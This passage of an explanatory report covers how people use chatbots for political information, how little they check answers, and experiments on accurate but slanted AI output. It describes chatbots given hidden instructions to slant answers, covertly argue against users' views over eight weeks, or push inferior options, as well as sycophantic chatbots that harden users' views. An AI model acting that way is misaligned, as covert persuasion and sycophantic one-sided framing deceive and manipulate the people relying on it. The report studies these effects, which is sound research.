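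| Verasight | 1,000 adults, March | Reasons for using chatbots to inform oneself about politics | 56% never do, so about 44% do |

Part of the gap exists because politics is a broader subject than elections. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain a new tariff is informing themselves about politics but may never have asked about an election. Another part comes from timing, since Pew asked about current use and Caucus AI asked about intentions, which people don't always carry out.

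Neither difference explains why one poll found that 9 percent had ever used AI for politics while another implied 44 percent. The form of the question probably matters more. Verasight's question began "When using AI chatbots to inform yourself about politics" and offered a list of reasons, so anyone who didn't use chatbots for this had to say so. The list may also have reminded people of times they had. A person who once asked a chatbot about a rumour might not call that learning about politics, but would recognise it in "fact-checking something I saw online", which 24 percent chose.

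The samples also differ. Pew recruits its panel at random, Verasight combines random sampling with online targeting, and Caucus AI's poll recruited people through digital advertisements and text messages. People who answer online advertisements may be more enthusiastic about chatbots than the average person. Random recruitment also has a weakness, because few of the people invited take part. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports a cumulative response rate of 3 percent.

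A writer can also change the percentage by changing the group it describes. Pew's 8 percent of adults is the same finding as 15 percent of chatbot users, since about half of adults use chatbots. The 8 percent figure is the right one for how many Americans asked a chatbot about the midterms. The 44 percent is closer to an upper limit for political use of any kind, including occasional use.

### Distrust among the public, trust among users

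Most Americans say they don't trust chatbots much. AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) polled 1,036 adults in July and August about fifteen sources of information on government. Chatbots came last, with 7 percent of respondents trusting them a great deal or quite a bit. Two-thirds said they would be not too likely, or not at all likely, to consider something factual because an AI had verified it.

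People who use chatbots for politics trust them more than the public does. In the poll that Anchor Change describes, 59 percent of these users trusted the answers. Of the British users Luettgau and colleagues surveyed, 87 percent found chatbots accurate. The public's low trust doesn't mean that users check carefully, because many of those who distrust chatbots don't use them.

The political users in the British survey suspected chatbots of bias more often than error. Only 13 percent called chatbots inaccurate, while 38 percent thought they had a partisan bias. Those who saw a bias disagreed about whether it leaned left or right. They may have been reacting to the answers or to what they had heard about AI companies, and a general suspicion of bias would not help them identify what a particular answer had left out. By contrast, Columbia Journalism Review describes research by Nick Hagar of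 Northwestern University in which all twenty people interviewed preferred AI to going directly to a news publisher, partly because they thought AI was less biased.

Users notice errors, or believe they do. According to Haner, 57 percent of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they encounter inaccurate information at least sometimes. That figure isn't an error rate, because it leaves out false statements that users believed and includes true statements that they took to be false.

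### What people say about checking, and what they click

AP-NORC asked people where they generally go first when they want to find out whether news about the midterms is true. An internet search was the most common answer, at 37 percent, and 4 percent named a chatbot. The question doesn't measure how often people want to find out. Searching also doesn't guarantee that they will reach a source, since most Americans now see AI summaries at least sometimes when they search. Someone who doubts a chatbot's answer and looks it up may just read another AI-written answer.

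Some people use chatbots to check claims. Of the 427 people in Pew's October survey who used chatbots for election information, 71 percent did so to check things they had heard or read elsewhere, with a margin of error of 5.7 points. They are relying on the chatbot's answer to be correct, unless they check that too.

Pew also has browsing data from March 2025. Lieb (2025), in *Google users are less likely to click on links*, reports that Google users who saw an AI summary followed links to other sites less often than those who didn't. This fits the worry that a finished answer discourages people from opening sources. But Google doesn't show summaries at random, so some of the difference could come from the kinds of searches that produce them. For example, someone searching for a bank's login page will nearly always click a link, while someone asking for the boiling point of water may not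 need to.

Clicks are also an imperfect measure of checking. One reader may open a link out of curiosity and never compare it with the summary, while another may skip the link because they already know the summary is right. Still, someone who opens no source hasn't checked one that time, even if they say facts are important. In AP-NORC's poll, 71 percent said it was extremely or very important that information they consider factual include an explanation of how it was gathered.

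Conversation logs seem to offer a more direct measure, and one figure from them is widely repeated. The US Federal Trade Commission has stated that more than 90 percent of the time, consumers accept AI answers without checking them. The New Republic traced the footnote to a Forbes article headlined "Anthropic: 91% of Users Do Not Fact-Check AI". Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, uses logged conversations to study how people use it.

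The headline is about the share of users who don't check answers, while the Commission's statement is about how often consumers accept an answer unchecked. If every user checked one answer in twenty, the share of users who don't check would be zero, but users would still accept 95 percent of answers unchecked. A reader who opened the cited article would find a number close to the Commission's and might not notice that it measured something else.

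Logs also leave out any checking that happens outside the chat. They show when a user asks Claude for a source or tells it that a figure looks wrong, but not when the user opens a library catalogue in another tab. Many conversations, such as a request to shorten an email, don't call for a check.

Suppose, as an invented example, that 9 conversations in 100 contain a visible check and that 40 of the 100 involve no factual claims worth checking. Users then visibly check 9 of the other 60, or 15 percent. If they checked another 6 of those outside the chat, the true rate would be 25 percent. That would leave 75 percent unchecked, which is still most of them but less than the 91 percent we would get by counting only visible checks across all 100 conversations.

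### The order of the Nobel Prizes

On 27 October 2025, Elon Musk launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia that his company's chatbot Grok produces, largely by adapting Wikipedia. Two weeks later, Tuquero (2025), in *Musk’s AI-powered Grokipedia*, reviewed a number of its articles for PolitiFact and found faults. For example, an entry on the Canadian singer Feist said that her father had died in May 2021, but cited a music ranking from 2017, when he was still alive.

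PolitiFact also objected to a sentence Grokipedia had added to the entry on the physics prize: "Physics is traditionally the first award presented in the Nobel Prize ceremony." The sentence had no citation, and PolitiFact wrote that it appeared to be wrong because the prize for physiology or medicine had come first in recent years.

In *We're not taking the fact-checking powers of AI seriously enough*, Mike Caulfield, who has spent about fifteen years teaching students to check facts, describes wanting to use the sentence as a classroom example of an AI error. To find out what kind of error it was, Caulfield entered it into Deep Background, a set of instructions of about 3,500 words that makes a commercial chatbot search for evidence and then test its first answer. The chatbot replied that Grokipedia was right.

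Caulfield opened the programme of the 2024 ceremony, which listed physics first. A second round of searching turned up a likely reason for the disagreement. The Nobel committees announce the medicine prize first, on a Monday in October, and the physics prize the next day. At the ceremony in December, physics comes first, following the order in Alfred Nobel's will. Because the programme gave no times, Caulfield also found a video of the ceremony and went through the awards in sequence. PolitiFact then confirmed the order with the Nobel Foundation, and on 5 December, 23 days after the article appeared, published a correction and removed the passage.

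This was about as plain as a factual claim can be. It named the event and the prize, and a user could check it against official documents. Caulfield, who has no inside knowledge, guesses that the checker read "presented" as "announced" and looked up the announcement schedule. Readers usually work out what to look up from a claim's wording, so this small misreading would have led the checker to a schedule for a different event. The schedule would be genuine and accurate, but it would seem to refute the claim.

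PolitiFact may have been more likely to make this mistake because it had already found errors on the site and expected more. Caulfield argues that people who expect AI to hallucinate often stop investigating once they think they have found an example. Asking another chatbot might not have helped. The free version of Google's AI Mode also confused the announcements with the ceremony when Caulfield gave it the sentence, though a paid version answered correctly.

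One case can't show how often checks go wrong, and this one became known because a fact-checking organisation made the mistake. It does show that someone checking a source can easily overlook whether the document and the statement are about the same thing. The case also supports the view that facts are easier to check than slant. Once Caulfield had found the programme and the video, PolitiFact and its critic could agree on the answer without having to agree about Grokipedia, which Caulfield calls "ridiculous", or about what a fair article on the Nobel Prize should include.

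### Fewer errors, fewer reasons to check

As chatbots make fewer obvious mistakes, users may stop looking for the remaining ones. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* raises this worry, and it is plausible. If one answer in five contains an error, a user who checks ten answers will find two errors on average. If one in a hundred does, the same user will find none about nine times in ten, and a user who keeps finding none has good reason to spend the time on something else.

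Axios gives no figures showing that checking has declined over time. It cites a March 2026 paper on service workers, which found that they failed to check AI-generated content mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. That suggests that supervision matters at work, but it doesn't show that workers check less when the tools improve. Pew's figure of 57 percent suggests that many people who get news from chatbots still have reminders that the answers can be wrong.

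Checking less may do little harm to people's knowledge of facts. Luettgau and colleagues ran randomised trials in which 2,858 people in Britain researched political topics. In the main trial, people who used a chatbot and people who searched the internet both came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost the same amount. The chatbot users finished 6 to 10 percent faster. The sessions were short, and the chatbots were models from 2024. The researchers also measured belief in statements they had chosen, so a participant could do well without knowing some other fact the chatbot had left out.

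A chatbot can stop making factual errors and still leave out information that voters need. States United Democracy Center's *AI and Elections* (2026) tested how chatbots answer voters' questions. Lee reports that factual errors by ChatGPT and Google's AI fell to zero in the 2026 test, but that ChatGPT failed to give the list of candidates for 88.9 percent of questions about candidates for governor. CyberScoop describes answers that named the Republican and the Democrat in a race but none of the third-party candidates. A voter who looked up both names would find them correct. The voter could find the missing candidates on the official list, but answers linked to a state election website less than 40 percent of the time.

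A decline in fact-checking could also make slant harder to notice. If a chatbot's numbers are nearly always right, users have less reason to open a report to confirm one, so they are less likely to see what the answer omitted.

### What a record of clicks leaves out

Researchers can judge whether an unchecked answer was slanted if they have its text and a baseline to compare it with. They also need to know which source the user would have opened, and how much of it they would have read, to judge whether checking would have revealed the slant. Surveys of chatbot use don't collect this information, and browsing records show at most which pages people visited.

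Suppose that three residents each read one of the three answers about the rent law, and none opens the housing office's report. Their browsing records would look the same, although one has missed a wrong figure and two have missed what their answers left out. Now suppose that each opens the report but looks up only the first figure in their answer. The records would show three visits to the right source, but only one resident would have caught an error. The other two would trust a slanted answer more than before.

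## Experiments on accurate but slanted answers

A slanted answer does harm only if it changes what its reader thinks or does. To test this, researchers randomly assign people to read differently slanted texts and then compare their opinions. Because the assignment is random, a difference too large to be due to chance must come from the texts.

### A strike and a student protest

Shu and colleagues ran the closest test of true but slanted answers. They asked 1,912 people, selected to resemble the American population, to read summaries of two historical events. One was the Seattle General Strike of February 1919, when 65,000 workers stopped work for several days. The other was a 1968 campaign by student groups for courses on the histories and cultures of students of colour, which led universities to set up ethnic studies departments.

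Each participant read one of four versions. One version came from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it political opinions taken from survey data and had it write from that point of view. All the AI summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their views on related current issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether curricula should advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

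The average was 3.47 for readers of Wikipedia, 3.57 for the default summaries, 3.67 for the liberal ones and 3.36 for the conservative ones. Compared with Wikipedia, the default summaries moved opinion by 0.1 points and the liberal ones by 0.21, calculated from unrounded averages. To compare studies that use different scales, researchers divide such a difference by the standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers vary. This gives 0.14 for the default summaries and 0.28 for the liberal ones. An effect of 0.14 is small. A randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would have a more liberal opinion than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. For the liberal summaries, it would be about 58 times in 100.

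The liberal summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts, between 0.18 and 0.21 points. The conservative summaries moved conservatives by 0.17 points but had no statistically significant effect on liberals or moderates. Shu and colleagues suggest that writing from a conservative viewpoint may have conflicted with the model's own political lean.

The experiment shows more clearly that deliberate slant sways readers (prompted bias) than that a model's ordinary answers do (latent bias). The default summaries had no significant effect within any of the three ideological groups. A small effect is easier to miss in a group than in the whole sample, but a further statistical analysis found moderate evidence of no effect in any group. That fits poorly with the overall shift of 0.1 points, which would require a shift in at least one group.

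In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with spoken conversations, talking to the AI shifted people's opinions even when the researchers had not told it to persuade anyone. This is some evidence that ordinary answers can influence opinions. But a conversation differs from a text in more than its slant, because people can argue back and the AI can respond to them.

Using Wikipedia as the baseline also limits the history experiment, which can show a difference between two texts but not which one is neutral. The default summaries may lean left, Wikipedia may lean right, or both may lean the same way to different degrees. Because every group read something, the comparison can't show how far any text moved people from their original opinions.

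Comparing readers of the liberal summaries with readers of the conservative ones avoids this problem, because it doesn't require deciding which summaries were fairer. The two groups ended up about 0.3 points apart, although both had read accurate accounts of the same events by the same model.

The experiment covered only two events and one model. Shu and colleagues also had GPT-4o summarise many similar events, such as race riots against Black Americans and protests against unions, and its default summaries again tended to have a liberal framing. That makes it less likely that the strike and the student campaign were unusual, but it doesn't show that the other summaries would change anyone's opinion.

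### Product reviews and the figure of 32 percent

The San Diego study of product reviews, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger effect. It reports a 32 percent increase in intended purchases. According to UC San Diego, the 70 participants said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases after reading a summary and in 52 percent after reading the original. That is an increase of 32 percentage points, or about 62 percent in relative terms.

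*How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, describes how the researchers measured how often summaries changed the framing. They had several models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each original and each summary as positive, negative or neutral. If the two labels differed, the researchers counted a change in framing.

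In the published version, summaries changed the framing in 26.42 percent of cases and followed the beginning of the text noticeably more closely than the middle in 10.12 percent. A summary that favors the beginning can miss the complaints in a review that opens with praise. The labels are a rough measure of framing because they record tone, so a summary that stayed positive but left out the one serious defect would count as consistent.

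The earlier version also breaks the changes down by direction. In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Three of the four models made reviews more positive about as often as less positive, each in roughly 7 to 8 percent of cases. The fourth made them less positive more than twice as often as more positive. The summaries distorted many reviews, but they show little sign of systematically favouring the products.

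The summaries that the 70 participants read were not typical either, because the researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as from negative to positive, according to UC San Diego. In the earlier version, only 1.4 to 2.2 percent of review summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. If 2 summaries in 100 did this, each raised purchases by 32 points and the other 98 had no effect, the average effect would be about 0.6 points. The average could be much closer to 32 points in a shop that showed customers only its most flattering summaries.

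These results all come from small or old models, including GPT-3.5-turbo, so the rates may be quite different for the chatbots people use in 2026. The purchases were also hypothetical, so participants who said yes to a headlamp in the survey spent no money.

### One-sided summaries beside balanced search results

Readers of the history summaries saw only one account. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested what happens when the information missing from a summary is elsewhere on the same page. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had twelve results in random order, of which four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral.

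For most participants, the page also included a summary of about 100 words by GPT-4o. The researchers had told the model to use only the twelve results and to highlight either the benefits or the harms, so the summary only repeated part of what was already on the page. A control group saw the results without a summary.

The summaries still moved opinions. On a scale from 1 to 6, with higher scores more favourable, the control group averaged 3.43. People who saw a summary of the benefits averaged 3.81, and those who saw a summary of the harms averaged 3.05. Each shift was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The harm summaries also shifted people's stated intentions by 0.35 points and their policy views by about as much. The benefit summaries had no clear effect on either.

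Where the summary appeared on the page mattered less than whether it appeared at all. A harm summary at the top of the page lowered attitudes by 0.26 points more than the same summary in the middle. The difference for benefit summaries was 0.15 points, which could be due to chance. Position had no clear effect on intentions or policy views.

Benefit summaries had more effect on the attitudes of people who knew little about the topic, which fits the argument that such readers are easier to mislead. But harm summaries moved attitudes by about the same amount regardless of how familiar people were with the topic. People who said they trusted AI were easier to sway on several measures, but not all.

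This result is evidence against the idea that users only need balanced sources close at hand, because one-sided summaries shifted opinion even when the opposing claims were on the page. But participants may not have read those claims closely. They spent a little over a minute and a half on the page on average, and they couldn't click on the results. Someone deciding whether to give a child raw milk might read more.

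Some of the material in the experiment was false, so it didn't test only accurate slant. One summary of harms included the unfounded fear that genetically modified food could affect human DNA. The control group saw the same false claims among its twelve results, so the difference between the groups still comes from what the summary selected and repeated. The overall averages don't show whether a selection of only true claims would have worked equally well.

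### How far true statements can go

Another experiment suggests that how well a model can persuade people using only accurate information depends on the claim. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for it or against it. When the model was free to lie, it could raise belief in the theory substantially as well as lower it. Telling the model to provide only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting the theory.

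Few true facts support a false theory, so a model limited to true statements soon runs out of arguments for it. But supporters and opponents of the rent law can both cite true findings, so a rule against false statements would not have changed either slanted answer. Making chatbots more accurate should therefore protect people better against false beliefs than against a one-sided view of a policy.

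### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these experiments, people read or discussed what the researchers gave them. In everyday use, a chatbot can slant an answer about economic policy only if the subject comes up. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion under that condition in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic arose naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

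Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, the equivalent of 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

| Experiment | What people saw | Shift in opinion (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues | Default AI summaries of history, compared with Wikipedia | 0.14 |
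| Shu and colleagues | Liberal AI summaries, compared with Wikipedia | 0.28 |
| Shu and colleagues | Conservative AI summaries, compared with Wikipedia | 0.13 |
| Xu and colleagues | A one-sided search summary, compared with the same results alone | 0.25 to 0.27 |
| Velez and colleagues | Eight weeks with a covertly arguing chatbot | 0.034 |
| Velez and colleagues | One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 |

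Part of the gap between covert and open persuasion probably comes from how much the chatbot can say. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems changed people's minds more reliably than champion debaters and professional canvassers. They traced the advantage to how quickly AI supplies large amounts of information. When they limited the AI to human speed and length, coached experts could match it. A chatbot that slips a point about tariffs into an answer about a shopping budget has little room for that much information.

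The field result depends on both how often people received a slanted answer and how much each answer moved them. If one such answer has a lasting effect of 0.14 standard deviations, as the default history summaries did, the average of 0.034 could mean that about one participant in four received one slanted answer and the rest received none. But it could also mean that everyone received several and each had almost no lasting effect. In the first case, but not the second, people who often discuss politics with a chatbot would be at more risk than the average suggests.

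Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into an openly persuasive conversation. This argument is strong for campaigns that try to change minds, but weaker when people ask about politics themselves, because a chatbot must select and frame facts to summarize a strike or a rent law.

The experiment also doesn't measure the effect of an ordinary chatbot's own slant, because its comparison group used an ordinary chatbot with its latent bias. If eight weeks with that chatbot had moved everyone slightly to the left, all three groups would have moved together and comparing them would not have revealed the shift. To measure the effect of that bias, researchers would need to compare the ordinary chatbot with a more balanced one or with no chatbot.

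### Advice on personal decisions

People may be easier to influence when they have no settled opinion. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about ordinary decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. These advisers shifted people's preferences towards that option by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and up to 20 in emotional ones.

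The 38 percentage points are far more than the 1 point, but the experiments differ in several ways. A person choosing a fitness tracker has probably never argued about fitness trackers, while many people have held a view on taxes or trade for years. Sabour's participants had also asked for a recommendation, so the biased advice was the main thing they read. Some of the bad options also involved falsehood, including a type of option that was a nonexistent product, which a source check could have exposed. The 38 points therefore don't measure the effect of slant alone.

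Advice can also change behaviour when nobody has tried to bias it. In *What Would Jeeves Do?*, Gorodnichenko and Heil (2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans and randomly assigned some of them to talk with an AI assistant about inflation for up to five minutes. Most asked about their household budget, and the assistant generally told them to cut spending. The advice changed how their inflation expectations affected their planned and actual spending, but left their understanding of economic concepts and their explanations of inflation largely unchanged.

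Cutting back may have been good advice for many of these households, so the study doesn't show that the assistant was slanted, but it does show that opinion questions can miss an effect. If a chatbot regularly favoured one kind of mortgage, its users might choose that mortgage without changing any opinion a survey would ask about.

### Whether small effects add up

A shift too small to matter for one person could matter across a population. Suppose that 10 percent of voters ask a chatbot about an election and that its slant makes 1 in 100 of them switch from one party to the other. One voter in 1,000 would then switch, changing the margin between the parties by 0.2 percentage points, which would affect the result only in a very close election.

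Even this assumes that the chatbot pushes everyone the same way, as latent bias in a popular model could. Sycophancy would instead push people towards whatever they already believe, which could move the two sides further apart without changing the average. The covert chatbot in the field experiment argued against each user's view, so its effect of 1 percentage point can't be read as a 1-point swing to either party.

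Effects could also build up in one person over time. If a slanted answer each week moved a reader by 0.14 standard deviations and none of the effect faded, the total after eight weeks would be 1.12, more than thirty times what Velez and colleagues found. Their participants may have received far fewer slanted answers than that, but the result doesn't support the idea that small effects quickly add up to large ones.

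They might not, because a second answer that repeats the findings of the first adds little, and people also hear from friends, newspapers and political opponents. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse the effect of a model that had promoted a conspiracy theory. People are less likely to correct an omission, though, because they have to notice it first.

Some writers doubt that experimental results carry over to everyday life. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in studies, campaigns and intelligence agencies would already be using it with visible results. Tadepalli finds no evidence that this has happened. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, also thinks the ability to persuade may be hard to turn into influence.

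Both mainly concern deliberate persuasion, which is a different problem from slant in ordinary answers. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. An accurate but slanted answer falls between the two, since readers can inspect the reasons it gives but not those it leaves out.

The lack of visible results is also weaker evidence about latent bias than about campaigns. A campaign has a start date and a target, so researchers know when and where to look for a change. A popular chatbot's default slant reaches all its users at once, mixed in with everything else they read. If it shifted their opinions by 1 percentage point over a year, a poll of 1,000 people would probably miss the change, because its margin of error is about 3 points.

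## Experiments on whether users notice slant

Accurate but slanted summaries can shift readers' opinions, though readers who notice the slant may be able to allow for it. A test of how well they notice needs to measure both how often they recognise a slanted answer and how often they raise a false alarm by calling a neutral answer biased. Otherwise, someone who calls every answer biased could get a perfect score for catching slanted answers while being wrong about every neutral one.

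### A chatbot in three political versions

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, had 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats talk with a chatbot and later asked them whether it was biased. The chatbot was one of three versions of GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023. The liberal version had hidden instructions to respond as a "radical left US Democrat", and the conservative version had hidden instructions to respond as a "radical right US Republican". Both were also instructed to avoid words that would reveal their slant, such as "liberal" or "Republican". The control version was instructed to respond as a neutral citizen. Nobody told the participants that the chatbot might be biased.

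In the opinion task, participants used the chatbot to learn about two little-known subjects, one that liberals usually support and one that conservatives usually support. The subjects included the Lacey Act of 1900, a law against trafficking in wildlife and plants, and covenant marriage, which requires counselling beforehand and allows fewer grounds for divorce. About 81 percent of opening messages asked what the subject was.

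One Republican asked the conservative version about multifamily zoning, which sets aside areas for buildings with several homes. The participant initially favoured expanding it and said in the chat that it would help people who can't afford to buy. The chatbot agreed that it could provide more housing, then listed overcrowding, traffic and lower property values. When the participant suggested that expensive buildings might cause fewer problems, the chatbot mentioned traffic again, along with strain on infrastructure. The participant replied, "You make some great points," and ended up strongly opposed to expanding it. The chatbot had attributed most of these objections to opponents of the laws, so a source check would probably have confirmed that opponents do raise them.

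In the budget task, participants played a mayor dividing spare money among schools, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They proposed a split, discussed it with the chatbot and made a final decision. Democrats who used the conservative chatbot cut the share for schools by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who used the liberal chatbot raised the share for schools by 5.0 points and cut the share for public safety by 6.6.

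The instructions for this task forbade exact figures, so the advice contained few statements that could be checked against a source. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4 label the persuasion techniques in the conversations, such as appeals to values or to authority, and found no significant difference between the versions. The versions may still have differed somewhat in technique, because the result was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.07) and the researchers checked only whether GPT-4's labels were reasonable, not whether it had missed any. The versions did differ in framing. The conservative one stressed "the safety of our citizens", while the liberal one recommended education and welfare "for a more equitable society".

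### How many noticed, and how many false alarms

After both tasks, participants said whether the models they had used seemed "biased in any way". Of the 188 people who had used a slanted version, 101 (54 percent) answered "likely yes" or "definitely yes", and the share was the same among Democrats and Republicans.

The 54 percent of slanted-version users who called it biased means little without the rate of false alarms, the share of neutral-version users who also called theirs biased, because people guessing at random would say "biased" about half the time. Fisher and colleagues don't state that rate, but it can be calculated from their appendix, which counts an answer as correct if the participant called a slanted version biased or the neutral version unbiased. Of the 299 participants, 195 answered correctly. Of those, 101 had used a slanted version, so the other 94 had used the neutral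 one. The neutral version had 111 users, so 17 of them, or 15 percent, called it biased.

| Version used | Called it biased | Called it unbiased | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal or conservative | 101 (54%) | 87 (46%) | 188 |
| Neutral | 17 (15%) | 94 (85%) | 111 |

If participants had only been guessing, they would have called both kinds of chatbot biased about equally often. The gap is nearly 40 percentage points, far too wide to be chance. Many people therefore noticed something. Suppose that 15 percent of people say "biased" whatever they read. Then a little under half of those who used a slanted version recognised the slant, and the other 8 or so percentage points of the 54 came from people who would have said "biased" anyway.

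The question also didn't ask which way the chatbot leaned, so a participant who mistook the conservative version for a liberal one would still count as having noticed the bias. The researchers had not limited the slanted versions to accurate claims, so someone might have answered "biased" because of a false statement. Some of the 17 false alarms may not have been mistakes, because the neutral version moved both Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on the subjects that liberals usually support.

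The 54 percent also depends on how well the researchers hid the slant. They tried several instructions and chose the word "radical" partly because it produced less obvious bias than the alternatives. With a cruder instruction, more people would probably have noticed, and a newer model might slant its answers more subtly than GPT-3.5 could.

### Whether noticing reduced the influence

Fisher and colleagues report that people who recognised the bias were influenced about as much as those who didn't, with no statistically significant difference in either task or for either party. If that is right, teaching people to notice slant would not be enough to protect them from it.

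But the study can't establish this. The researchers chose a sample size to detect differences between the three versions, and they warn that it may be too small to detect an effect of noticing. They also measured noticing after the conversations, so being persuaded might have stopped some people from thinking the chatbot was biased, and resisting it might have made others quicker to call it biased. People who noticed also differed from the rest in other ways. Among Republicans, for example, those who judged the chatbot correctly were about five years younger on average.

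The statistical model also doesn't test whether people who correctly judged the chatbot's slant moved less in its direction. Its single term for noticing measures whether they moved further left or right overall. Suppose the liberal version moves people 2 points to the left if they miss the slant and 1 point if they notice it, and the conservative version moves people to the right by the same amounts. Noticing then halves the influence. But if those who notice and those who don't are each split equally between the versions, the average movement is zero in both groups, so the term would show no effect.

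The same problem affects the study's most hopeful finding, that people who knew more about AI were less susceptible. The clearest evidence is that Democrats who rated their own knowledge of AI as above average moved further against the conservative subjects than other Democrats did. That looks like resistance among those who used the conservative version, but among those who used the liberal version it means going along with the chatbot. Only 49 Democrats rated their knowledge this highly, and the researchers call the result a reason for further study.

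### When a chatbot agrees with the user

Fisher and colleagues' figure of 54 percent combines people whose chatbot shared their politics with people whose chatbot opposed them. Other experiments suggest that whether the chatbot agrees with the user makes a large difference. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four models. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*, participants first gave their views on gun control and said how certain they were. They then talked with a chatbot told to validate their beliefs, one told to challenge them, or one given neither instruction.

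Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeing ones highly biased. Yet the agreeable chatbots made participants' views more extreme and more certain. Rathje and colleagues traced that effect to a one-sided presentation of facts, while flattery mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. Participants therefore failed to notice a kind of slant that checking sources would not reveal either.

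The disagreeing chatbots may also have been blunter, which could explain part of the difference. But if people judged bias by how evenly a chatbot presented the facts, they should not have considered the agreeable ones unbiased.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found something similar in advice about personal conflicts. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel with a chatbot over eight turns. Afterwards, those who got a sycophantic chatbot were more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends than those whose chatbot disapproved of what they had done. They also trusted their chatbot more. Participants often described sycophantic models as "objective", "fair" or "honest".

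The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A user who has just described a quarrel knows that someone else was involved, so it is unusually easy for them to think of what the reply left out. But they may not want to, and no document would show them that it is missing.

In a separate experiment, 801 people imagined themselves in such a conflict, read a reply and rated how objective the adviser was. Sycophancy had a stronger effect on those who rated the adviser as more objective. This doesn't by itself show that sycophantic replies seemed more objective than critical ones. Cheng and colleagues also had trouble finding a neutral reply for comparison, because people often read replies meant to be neutral as implicit approval.

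### Readers who bring different baselines

People can also see bias in a balanced account. In the hostile media phenomenon, both sides see the same article as biased against them. The name comes from a study of news coverage of a massacre in Beirut, cited in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026).

This can happen to reasonable readers. Suppose a supporter of the rent law believes eight of the ten best findings favour it, and an opponent believes only two do. Both read an answer that gives five findings on each side. The supporter thinks the answer leaves out three good findings for the law and includes three weak ones against it, and the opponent thinks the reverse. Each has compared the answer with a baseline, as a careful reader should, but the baseline is their own opinion. The supporter would think an answer was fair if it gave eight findings for the law and two against, which may be why sycophantic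 chatbots seem unbiased.

In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate newer models' answers on 20 divisive issues without knowing which model had written them. Participants said whether they approved of each answer, whether it was biased, whether it was fair, and whether it included their own view. All four ratings were correlated, so people who call an answer biased may mean little more than that they dislike it.

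The same study also shows that partisans don't always see balance as hostile. Some of the answers gave each side one short paragraph and ended by acknowledging that reasonable people disagree. Approval of these answers differed by less than 5 percent on average between the two sides of an issue, and was less than 10 percent lower than people's approval of answers that argued only for their own side. Perhaps it helped that readers could see their side's case in its own paragraph. The favourable parts are easier to overlook in a report that mixes the two sides.

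### Left-leaning answers that both parties recognised

In a study by Andrew Hall of Stanford University, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, Democrats saw a left lean in chatbot answers that favoured their own party. They would not have done so if they judged bias only by whether an answer agreed with them. The researchers put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and showed the answers to Americans without naming the models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), 10,007 people compared answers head to head, making 18 evaluations each and 180,126 in total.

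Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that on 18 of the 30 questions, people saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans saw a slant in the models of all eight companies, while Democrats saw a weaker one in the models of seven. People saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, about four times as strong as in Google's.

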